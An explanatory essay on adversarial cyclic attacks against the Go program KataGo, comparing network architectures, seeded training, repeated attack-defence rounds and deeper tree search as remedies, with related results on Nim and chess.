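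The retrained adversary tended to put small groups inside the ring and to fill most of the board. In one game, the agent completed its ring on move 248 and captured the group inside it on move 255. The capture should have helped the agent, but the adversary built another group in the same space. By move 283 the ring was doomed, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

The agent also misjudged rings on 11×11 boards, where the original adversary had built no rings against KataGo. A network can therefore misjudge rings even where the attack is hard to carry out. Errors on such small boards also count against the idea that the only problem is moving information over long distances.

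### What the transformer rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and according to the web page, the experiment rules them out as the root cause. The experiment refutes the claim that only convolutional networks have this weakness, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's errors, since two designs can fail at the same task for different reasons.

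The transformer and KataGo may also have learned the same shortcut. Attention lets the transformer combine information from any points on the board, but it does not determine which stones belong to the same group. The network still has to compute that from the connections between stones, and one way is to add up partial counts along them. A transformer that did this without recording where each count came from could make the same error on a ring. The original adversary's strategy was developed against KataGo but also won a few games against the transformer unchanged, which is consistent with a shared shortcut.

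Before the experiment, Wu said that a transformer might or might not be vulnerable, and that the theory only made it easier to see why convolutional networks would be. The result therefore weakens the case against convolution in particular, but leaves open the broader idea that networks tend to learn a counting method that fails on loops.

Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or another design, would solve the problem. Their agent had 16 layers and relatively little training, and it needed far more search than KataGo to play at a professional level. These limits may partly explain its failure. But KataGo misjudged rings despite far more training, so there is no strong reason to expect that more self-play alone would have fixed the transformer.

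### A hybrid that does better

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which combine information from the whole board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the network.

The 19×19 Go experiment compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. To save computing time, both networks learned from games between strong amateurs on Tygem, an online Go server, instead of from self-play. They trained on the same million games for the same number of steps.

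The team then used 24 games in which Wang's cyclic adversary had built a ring against KataGo. In the first test, each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

On this scale, a confident but wrong prediction has an error close to 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore badly wrong on average, while the hybrid did about as well as always predicting 0. The hybrid could also have reached that average by confidently judging about three quarters of the rings correctly and the rest incorrectly.

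In the second test, the networks played on against the adversary from positions where the ring was already on the board, with 30 games from each of the 24 openings. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of games and the hybrid in 23.91%. The hybrid was also somewhat stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. That difference seems too small to explain why the hybrid lost to the attack only about a third as often.

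Since the two networks trained on the same games, scarce data alone cannot explain the difference between them. The design must affect how well a network generalises from the few rings it sees, as the architecture explanation predicts. But Ju and colleagues compared only one trained network of each type, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap.

The convolutional network had never trained on its own games, but it still misjudged rings badly and lost. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Human games share one of self-play's limitations, however, because they also contain very few vulnerable rings.

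The hybrid is still not secure, since it lost almost a quarter of its games to an adversary that had trained only against KataGo. It might also do much worse against an adversary trained to beat it. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to an adversary it had not played before, but 78% to one trained against it. The two networks' figures are not directly comparable, because Ju and colleagues started their games with the ring in place.

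### Larger kernels and newer transformers

A less drastic change is to enlarge the kernel, the patch of the board that a convolutional layer reads at once. A 7×7 kernel moves information three points per layer instead of one. Gleave's team tried larger kernels and saw no improvement on rings.

They considered this result inconclusive for two reasons. A network with larger kernels may still favour local methods, and they had trained their networks on old KataGo games instead of new self-play. Those games contained few rings and probably included some doomed ones labelled as safe, so even a better design could have learned the same mistake from them.

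Wu told Go Magic that one of KataGo's first improvements to AlphaZero's design was a way to combine information from the whole board in a single layer, so the network was never purely local. This helps with questions such as who is ahead or whether a distant ko matters, and it made KataGo much stronger. But a summary of the whole board does not record which liberties belong to which group, so it would not prevent the error Wu's theory describes.

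Transformers have since become much more competitive at Go. KataGo's training website announced the first official support for them on July 29, 2026, calling the new networks "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The project began using them for self-play in late August, and its top-rated network is now a transformer. The earlier finding that transformers play worse than convolutional networks for the same amount of computation is therefore out of date.

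The announcements report playing strength and speed but no results against cyclic attacks. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training has included extra ring positions since December 2022. A transformer might handle rings well because of those positions rather than its design. To find out which, researchers would have to compare it with a convolutional network trained on the same data.

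### How design and self-play can combine

Wang and colleagues wondered whether the flaw came from convolutional networks or from AlphaZero-style training. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that it could come from both, and described how a poor design might make an agent keep cycling through the same strategies.

Suppose a network cannot learn to recognise rings in general, and an adversary beats it with rings in the top-left corner. With further training, the network learns to defend that corner and stops losing. The adversary then switches to the top right and wins the same way. The network learns to defend the top right but forgets how to defend the top left, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. The network cannot escape the cycle by never forming large groups, because it would then lose ordinary games.

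In this account, the network's design prevents it from learning the one response that would work everywhere, so training can find only partial responses. The cause is then partly the design and partly self-play going in circles, but an observer would blame only self-play after seeing just the games, or only the design after seeing just the network's errors.

Later results support part of this story. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against a version of KataGo that had practised on rings, it won again, and in a sample game the ring had moved from a corner to the middle of one side. Tseng and colleagues later ran a nine-round contest between an adversary and its victim. The final victim lost to new versions of the attack, but with some search it could still beat all the earlier adversaries. The researchers attribute this to a training window large enough to hold games from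 every round. The experiment therefore fits Gwern's argument about generalisation, since each defence failed to generalise to the next kind of ring, but not the argument about forgetting.

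## Does training on the missing positions remove the weakness?

If KataGo misjudges rings only because self-play rarely produces them, adding ring positions to its training should fix the problem. KataGo should also then judge slightly different rings correctly, since its skill in ordinary fights carries over to fights it has never seen. KataGo's official training has included ring positions since December 2022, and researchers have trained new adversaries against the resulting networks.

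More ordinary self-play does not seem to help. Tseng and colleagues tested their vision transformer and a ten-block convolutional network at many points in training, and both became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they became stronger. One possible reason is that a network has to learn the faulty shortcut for judging groups before an adversary can exploit it.

### Starting games from ring positions

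Wu starts a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions where an attack on a ring is already under way. Both copies then play on as usual, and the result becomes the label for every position in the game. The share was 0.08% at first, or about 1,000 games in a training window of 1.2 million. Wu based the first positions on the original adversary's strategy and later added others that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

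KataGo already used this method for other blind spots. According to Tseng and colleagues, 14% of its self-play games start from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Some come from the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed until Wu added positions from it. The vision transformer trained without those positions and misplayed the opening in its loss to Ryan Li. This is good evidence that seeding can cure a weakness caused by missing data. But the Flying Dagger always starts from the same corner arrangement, whereas rings can form almost anywhere and in many shapes.

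Seeding also worked against the original cyclic adversary, whose win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. KataGo trained for about 970 million steps in the first five months of seeding, so that timing is consistent with Wu's report that many evaluations changed dramatically within two months. The retrained networks eventually stopped losing to that adversary.

Unreliable labels may explain the delay. If a seeded game starts a few moves before the capture, the search will find the capture and the label will be right. If it starts fifty moves earlier, both copies may overlook the attack, and the label may be wrong. The network would then have to learn the late positions before games started from the earlier ones could produce reliable labels.

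### New adversaries against the retrained networks

Beating an old adversary is a weak test because that adversary cannot adapt. Wang and colleagues therefore resumed training the original adversary against a KataGo network that had trained on rings for five months. Tseng and colleagues later trained two more adversaries starting from the resulting one, and all three still won by capturing rings.

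| KataGo network | Time since seeding began | Extra training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

Each row has a different adversary, and some adversaries found better attacks than others, so the rising win rates do not mean that seeding made KataGo worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat earlier networks, so at least part of the weakness it exploited was already there. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 adversary needed more training because it happened to settle on a narrow form of attack that was hard to improve.

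All three win rates are well below the 97% that the original adversary achieved against a network without ring training. The attacks also became more specialised. The original adversary built rings around a variety of shapes, while the one trained against the December 2023 network made nearly the same inner shape every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on the seeded games stopped many other versions of the attack from working.

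In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the seeded set. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than after the first seeding in 2022. The same update also ended the gift attack. But the next adversary used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the updated network. Its extra training took 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's training, or 9% including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries.

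Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand also suggest that the seeded games had covered some rings better than others. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrow attack, but beat it on the third attempt with the large ring, even though it was then using 4,096 visits.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing a larger series of networks that month, but the team would have had to update its custom software to run them.

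Training has continued since then. The May 2024 network was trained on 4.3 billion positions, and by 2026 the latest one listed on KataGo's training website had been trained on 5.9 billion. In April 2026 the project started using a still larger network for self-play, trained by the developer hzy and the company ZhiziGo, and that summer it turned to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after it switched to a transformer, but that is a vendor's general impression, with no mention of rings.

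In an All Things Go podcast interview, published in edited form by Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Even after extensive training on rings, some unusual combination of liberties, eyes and kos can defeat the network if the ring is large enough. The newer networks are much stronger, but ordinary strength is a poor guide to whether the weakness remains, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the original adversary.

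### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent may be too little. Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger amount, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again.

KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Because it learned only from its own moves, the games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary runs, KataGo often became much worse at ordinary Go when 20% or more of the data came from games against the adversary, and it learned to beat the adversary more slowly when the share was 5% or less.

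This method avoids one problem with seeding. The adversary can capture a ring, so if KataGo doesn't respond to the threat, it is likely to lose and the game to receive the right label. Nobody has to choose the positions by hand either.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but the team kept training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect record. Finding each new attack took far longer than training KataGo to beat it.

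| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | The new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Smaller ring, nearer the centre along one axis |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Small group at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Similar group, larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Little change |
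| 7 | 20 | 491 | Inner group with one to three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | Inner group usually with one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Small diamond-shaped group |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits. Including the training it had inherited, this adversary took 26% as much compute to train as the KataGo network did. The team did not train KataGo against this last adversary.

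The nine rounds also provided less variety than one might expect. The team developed each adversary from the previous one. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did especially poorly when KataGo used 16 visits or more, because the team had trained them only against KataGo at low search settings. KataGo therefore spent three of the later rounds training against weak attacks.

The training also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one. The final network was still clearly superhuman. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason it got weaker, since the team had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to simplify the experiment.

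### How small changes beat the defence

Most of the new attacks differed mainly in the adversary's group inside the ring. After the second round, for example, KataGo had met rings around both small living groups and very large ones, and the adversary changed how it built the ring. Earlier it had set up the inner group first and let KataGo take the territory around it. Now it marked out its own territory, with the future inner group at the edge, and let KataGo invade. KataGo's invading stones cut the group off and completed the ring around it. Later the adversary added kos to the inner group, but by the end it used a simple diamond instead.

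These differences barely affect how a person should respond, because capturing the inner group still saves the ring. Tseng and colleagues think anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn the defence again each time.

The team also tested the final network against an attacker that had not been trained in the nine rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, and trained it directly against that network. It also discovered rings, and won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much compute as KataGo. With 256 visits for KataGo, it took about 500 GPU-days to reach a 60% win rate, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. Against deeper search, at 4,096 visits, it won only 4% of games.

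In this attack, KataGo's ring contains bamboo joints, a shape made of two parallel pairs of stones with a gap one point wide between them. The joint is normally a secure connection because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and then threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects, as it would in an ordinary game, but this fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing one of the adversary's exposed stones.

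Both methods of adding rings to the training data left some of the same gaps. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played. That network's training on rings used hand-picked positions, while the adversary's usual opponent was trained on games against other adversaries. The two networks shared a good deal of other training data, which may explain some of the overlap.

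### More varied positions and opponents

Both methods require knowing in advance that rings are the problem. A more general remedy would vary the agent's opponents or starting positions enough to expose weaknesses nobody has noticed yet.

In population-based training, the agent plays against a group of different opponents instead of only its current self. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suggested that earlier defences had failed against new adversaries because the agents had not trained against enough different ones. They measured robustness by how long a new adversary had to train before it could beat the agent. In two simple environments, adversaries had to train for longer against agents trained with a population, and larger populations increased that time further. This supports the sampling explanation, but the environments were far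 simpler than Go, and making an attack take longer to train does not remove the weakness.

Patwa (2026) studied opponent pools in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* and found no such benefit, but measured only strength. Patwa trained agents to play Big 2, a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Some agents played against their current selves, some against earlier versions of themselves, and some only against a rule-based program called Smart. Patwa then tested them against three copies of Smart, where an equally good player would win 25% of games.

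| Opponents in training | Win rate against Smart |
|---|---|
| Current self | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 37.8% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games and a single training run, so a three-point gap could be due to chance. But training against earlier versions also gave lower win rates against two other test opponents, and did so again when Patwa repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm. Patwa suggests that the agent wasted time on old mistakes it could already beat, but says the extra variety might still improve robustness in a longer run. Checking this would require a test against a newly trained adversary.

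More surprisingly, agents that trained only against Smart did worst against Smart. Patwa attributes this to the opponent's predictability, which keeps leading games into the same few situations. An agent can therefore learn too little even about a fixed opponent if its training games vary too little.

Trudeau and Bowling varied the starting positions. Their version of AlphaZero, Go-Exploit, starts many of its self-play games from an archive of positions that earlier games or searches had reached. These games are shorter, so the same amount of play produces more independent results to learn from. On Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero and became stronger. But Trudeau and Bowling measured strength against reference opponents and in direct matches, not resistance to an adversary trained to beat the agent. The archive also comes from the agent's own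 games and searches, so it will lack any type of position that neither reaches.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, take their starting positions from games by other skilled players. If $d_0$ is the usual way of starting a game and $d_D$ picks a recorded position at random, training games start from the mixture

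$$(1 - \beta)\,d_0 + \beta\,d_D$$

where $\beta$ is the share of games that start from recorded positions. KataGo's ring training is of the same form, and began with $\beta = 0.0008$.

Lanier and colleagues measured robustness in versions of small card games, including Kuhn poker, in which the agent has to walk across a grid to carry out each decision. The walking makes useful positions hard to reach by chance, but the researchers can still convert the agent's strategy back to the original card game and calculate its exploitability exactly. With the same training budget, agents that started from recorded positions were less exploitable in games that were harder to explore.

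They also found that altered starting positions can distort what an agent learns in games with hidden information. In poker, the meaning of a bet depends on how often players make it with each hand, and altering how games start can change those frequencies. The researchers reduced this problem by telling the agent whether each game had started normally. Go has no hidden information, so the correct result from a position does not depend on how often that position appears in training, as long as the network is also told which moves superko forbids. Adding rings therefore does not change what KataGo should learn about other positions, though it can take up training time and network capacity.

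The method relies on the recorded games covering the strategies that matter, but human Go games contain few vulnerable rings. Such archives would probably help more with weaknesses that appear regularly in human games but not in the agent's own.

To build an opening book for 9×9 Go, Wu also trained one of KataGo's networks for a few months on that board size alone, using a much wider variety of positions, including many that it had misjudged. In the podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that this made the network a lot better but left many doubtful evaluations in side variations. This suggests that months of targeted training can leave gaps even on a board with less than a quarter as many points as the standard 19×19 board. However, the remaining errors may reflect the difficulty of the game rather than brittleness, since 9×9 Go is also too complicated for people to solve.

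### Too few rings or too little generalisation

The speed of the defences favours the sampling explanation. In five of the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary with at most 20 GPU-days of training, under 0.1% of the compute used to train the original network. The network could only have learned so quickly if its design allowed it to judge at least many doomed rings correctly, which ordinary self-play had not taught it to do.

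Some of what the network learned also helped it against a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested the networks from each round against the adversary trained on KataGo's December 2023 network, which none of them had faced. Their defence improved steadily over the first four rounds and then levelled off, and the adversary won only 5% of its games against the final network. These results rule out the extreme view that the network memorises each attack separately and learns nothing else from it.

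But the improvement was far smaller than a general rule would give. A player who counts the liberties of the ring and of the group inside it can use the same method whether the inner group is large, small or diamond-shaped. KataGo kept losing when the inner group's size or shape changed, even after training on thousands of games in which the outcome depended on a ring. The architecture explanation predicts this if the network's shortcut is easier to correct for particular shapes than to replace. The task-structure explanation predicts something similar if gradient descent has trouble finding the general rule at all.

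A defender of the sampling explanation can argue that the training included too few of the missing positions. This objection is reasonable for KataGo's official training, where only a few games in a thousand start with a ring, but less convincing for the nine-round experiment, where games against the adversary made up about 10% of the data. In preliminary runs with different mixtures, the team measured how quickly KataGo learned to beat the original adversary and how much ordinary strength it lost, but not whether a larger share of adversary games would help against new attacks.

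The objection is stronger when it concerns variety. KataGo saw many games in the nine rounds, but they came from one line of related adversaries. Wu's ten or so questions about a ring have roughly a thousand combinations of answers, and nine adversaries would cover only a small part of them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They say the main obstacle is the resources needed to find new attacks, and suggest developing more efficient ways to produce them.

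Even if that worked, sampling would be only part of the explanation. A person can learn the defence from a few examples and apply it to the other combinations, whereas KataGo seems to need examples of many of them. How many examples a network needs also depends on its design. Ju and colleagues trained a hybrid network and a convolutional network on the same human games, and the hybrid lost to the cyclic attack about a third as often. The shortage of rings explains how the mistake survived ordinary self-play, but the network's limited generalisation from one ring to the next better explains why KataGo kept losing after ring training.

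## Does deeper search remove the weakness?

Search can correct a network's mistakes without more training. KataGo's network may rate a ring of stones as safe when it will be captured, but a deep enough search will reach the capture. If a mistake persists even with a very large search, the prior may be directing visits away from the right move, the value network may be misjudging the positions that follow, or the consequences may be too many moves ahead for the search to reach.

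### Why tree search must succeed eventually

In a finite game, MCTS finds the best move if it runs for long enough. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) explains why this is true of UCT, an older selection rule that uses no policy network. Under UCT, a move's exploration bonus grows whenever the search picks a different move. The search therefore always tries a move again eventually, however bad it looks, and visits every position infinitely often. The tree fills with finished games, whose results are exact, and the best moves eventually get nearly all the visits.

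The PUCT rule works the same way as long as no move has a prior of zero. Suppose a move's average value is lower than the favourite's by a gap $g$. It gets another visit when its exploration term exceeds $g$ (ignoring the favourite's own small term), so after $N$ visits in total its count $n$ is roughly given by

$$n + 1 \approx \frac{c\,P\sqrt{N}}{g}$$

The exploration bonus for a move that isn't being visited grows without limit as the search continues, but four times as much search only doubles it. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.1% and an estimated value 0.5 below the best move's gets only about six of the first ten million visits.

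The delays compound when a good plan needs several unpromising moves in a row. If $n$ visits to one position require about $n^2$ visits to the position before it, they require about $n^4$ to the one before that. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* says that the phase before the guarantee applies "may last very long".

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, calculated how long for AlphaZero's rule in an artificial game with $D$ steps. At each step the player can stop and collect a reward or continue for nothing. With 20 steps, stopping immediately pays 0.95, stopping one step later pays 0.90, and so on down to zero, but continuing to the end pays 1. If both choices always have the same prior, the number of visits needed to reach the end is at least

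$$2^{2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

where $c$ is now the exploration constant multiplied by the prior. For 20 steps and $c = 2$ this comes to $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Orseau and Munos print an even larger number for this example, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2. Trying every sequence of choices would take about a million steps.

This bound is a worst case. Orseau and Munos point out that it would not apply to a search that never revisits a finished game, and a good policy network could find the end much sooner. Still, the game is hard because the rewards lead the search away from the best line. An adversary trains to create positions that mislead KataGo's search in much the same way.

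Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied milder cases by planting simple winning strategies in artificial game trees. UCT's running time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. They also found that averaging slows recovery from an early mistake. Suppose a move has averaged −0.9 over 1,000 visits when the search discovers a continuation that always wins. Even if every further visit returns +1, the average needs 900 more visits to reach zero.

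### Nine visits in four million

In the Nim position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the nim-sum is 11, and the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which makes the nim-sum zero. The policy network that Zhou and Riis trained assigns a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from that heap, which loses.

Zhou and Riis then searched the position with up to 4,194,304 simulations, each of which adds one visit. The winning move's share of the visits fell from 1.56% after 64 simulations to 0.0015% after 65,536 and 0.00021% at the end. They interpret the falling share as the search reinforcing the wrong prior. But these shares correspond to one visit after 64 simulations, still one after 65,536, and about nine after 4,194,304.

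Their selection formula shows why. A move's exploration term is

$$P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}\left(0.25 + \ln\frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}\right)$$

The part in brackets replaces the usual constant and grows as the search continues. Zhou and Riis do not report the winning move's prior, but it is at most 0.2%, the prior of the fourth-ranked move. Suppose it is 0.02%, and the move's average value stays 0.25 below those of the moves the search selects. The search will then visit the move again only when its exploration term reaches about 0.25.

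| Total visits | Part in brackets | Visits to the winning move | Exploration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4,194,304 | 5.62 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 4,194,304 | 5.62 | 9 | 0.23 |

After 65,536 total visits, the move is still far from a second visit, and after 4,194,304 it has nine. Other pairs of values for the prior and the gap fit the reported counts equally well, provided the prior is about 0.0008 times the gap. The exploration setting is not unusually low either, since the part in brackets exceeds KataGo's 1.1 after around 26,000 visits.

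The 97.4% prior matters less than it seems to. The value network correctly rates the position after that move at −0.99, so the search soon shifts most of its visits to other moves. With the same gap of 0.25, the move would receive about 45,000 of the 4.2 million visits, or 1%. The rest would go to other losing moves that look slightly less bad.

The winning move stayed at one visit for so long that the value network must also have misjudged the position after it. If that first visit had returned a better value than the other moves' averages, the search would soon have tried the move again. The network therefore gave the move both a low prior and a low value, and the low prior kept the search from collecting the evidence that would have corrected the value.

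The search had enough computation to find the winning move. Only 2,880 different positions can arise from this one, and the search ran nearly 1,500 times that many simulations. A program that worked out each position once would have found the move almost immediately.

Both explanations fit this failure. The task-structure explanation fits because choosing between seven and eight counters requires the nim-sum. The sampling explanation fits because the position arises only after the first player makes a losing move, taking two counters from the heap of seven. The trained policy gives 99.8% of the probability to two other opening moves, so a trained agent would rarely see this position. An untrained agent choosing at random would open this way in about one game in 25, but its games would provide very unreliable labels.

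### Where search recovers, and where it learns nothing

Search does better in the six-heap position [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], where the only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. The four moves the policy network rates highest all lose, but the top one has a prior of only 47.4%. The winning move had three visits after 64 simulations and still had three after 1,024. It had 53.7% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% by the end of the search.

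The delay probably came from the move that takes nine counters, which the value network wrongly gave an 81% chance of winning. This error is easy to expose because the opponent can win by removing the last counter from that heap. Once the search had examined such replies often enough, the move's average value would have fallen. The network rated the other three moves it ranked highly at −0.97 or lower, so few strong alternatives to the winning move would have remained.

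Deeper search does not remove the weakness at the start of the seven-heap game, [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13]. The nim-sum is 15, so the winning moves are to take three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine as a winning move, but it leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses, so their figures for it should be set aside. The other two moves they list are correct, and these had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits after 4,194,304 simulations.

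That is about 48,000 and 27,000 visits, so the prior did not prevent the search from exploring these moves. An even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%. But the value network rates every resulting position close to zero, so tens of thousands of visits give almost no information about which move is better. The search would have to reach the end of the game to get exact results, and a game can last 49 moves.

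Rarity is a poor explanation for this failure, because every self-play game starts from this position. Task structure explains it better, although the unreliable labels and short training run could also have made the value network this uninformative.

### Two chess mates

Zhou and Riis also tested Leela Chess Zero on forced mates. In one position, White wins in two moves by sacrificing the queen and then mating with the knight. The policy network gave a probability of 60.7% to moving the knight immediately and only 16.0% to the queen sacrifice. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate at the fifteenth.

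Another position comes from a game between Leela and Stockfish, in which Leela had blundered into a forced mate in five. When Zhou and Riis gave Leela the position from White's side, it did not find the mate after searching more than a million positions. The first move of the mate had a prior of 16.5%, almost the same as the queen sacrifice, and the value network rated it about as highly as the move with the highest prior. The search must therefore have visited this move many times.

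The difficulty probably comes later in the sequence. White gives up a piece on the second move, and the mate that justifies it comes three moves later. Zhou and Riis do not report the priors for these later moves, but a low prior on the sacrifice would explain why so many visits to the first move were not enough. They attribute the failure partly to MCTS itself, noting that the alpha-beta search used by conventional chess programs typically finds such mates almost instantly. Alpha-beta search skips a line only when it can show that the line will not affect the result.

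Positions where one plausible move allows a strong reply are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues studied 50 grandmaster games and found at least one such position in 52% of them. They identified these positions by large disagreements between exhaustive searches two and eight levels deep. They also gave UCT a conventional chess program's position evaluator, but after 50,000 iterations UCT was only about as strong as a two-level exhaustive search with the same evaluator. They suggest that sampling search did better at Go mainly because chess and Go have different kinds of search space. AlphaZero's networks later made this type of search much stronger at chess, but the mate in five shows that it can still miss a narrow forced line.

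### Go attacks at higher visit counts

The attacks on KataGo provide a larger test, because the researchers could keep the adversary fixed and give KataGo more visits. The table uses results from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* and from Tseng and colleagues. To make tests with different ranges of visits easier to compare, the last column converts each win rate into odds (wins per loss) and gives the average factor by which each doubling of KataGo's visits divides those odds.

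| Attack | With fewer visits | With more visits | Odds divided by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rings, 2022 network | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 1.3 |
| Large rings, May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| Ninth adversary, network from the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| Narrow rings, December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 1.5 |
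| Retrained rings, May 2023 network | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1.4 |
| Bamboo joints, network from the nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 4.7 |
| Passing, 2022 network | 88% at 8 | 8% at 16 | about 80 |

Deeper search helps against every attack, but by very different amounts. Doubling the visits almost eliminates the pass attack and greatly weakens the bamboo-joint attack, but it cuts the odds of most ring attacks by only a fifth to a third. Some figures are rough because the results at ten million visits come from 50 games and those at 100,000 visits from 40.

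The gift attack also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. As a baseline for how quickly an attack should weaken, Tseng and colleagues measured how well KataGo does with increasing search against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. KataGo needed relatively little extra search to start winning against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks, but it needed more search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat the copy.

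Making KataGo safer through deeper search takes a lot of compute. At ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the original adversary still won 72% of games. The adversary used only 600 visits for its own moves, and more visits did not help it, so it was not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

These win rates may exaggerate how much search helps. The adversary's predictions of KataGo's replies get worse as KataGo searches more. At a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games. A Go expert found that in five of those nine, the adversary had reached a winning position and then blundered. When Wang and colleagues let the adversary model some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Converting those positions into wins would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

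Wang and colleagues therefore also tested KataGo's judgement directly. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits, and returned to the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. Since the positions were fixed, neither worse predictions by the adversary nor a change in how often KataGo forms rings can explain the improvement.

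The final adversary's games were harder for KataGo. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Short oversights and long-range mistakes

How quickly search fixes a mistake depends largely on how soon the mistake's consequences appear on the board. In the bamboo-joint attack, the adversary captures the ring on the move after KataGo's mistake. In the gift attack, the superko rule blocks KataGo's recapture two moves after the gift, and search finds this because it applies the actual rules.

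Wang and colleagues counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the earliest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves that KataGo played. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games where KataGo searched less and 8.4 moves in 25 games where it used ten million visits. The final adversary had trained against deeper search than the earlier version, so it had probably learned to set up captures that take more moves.

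During those moves, KataGo's value network often continues to rate the ring as safe, so a search that stops one move short of the capture often returns the same wrong evaluation as one that stops at the first move. Suppose each of the attacker's moves receives a tenth of the visits at its turn, and KataGo's replies are forced. Then one visit in 1,000 reaches a capture that takes three attacking moves, and one in 100,000 reaches a capture that takes five. Even when some visits reach the capture, their few bad results for KataGo have to outweigh many good ones in the average.

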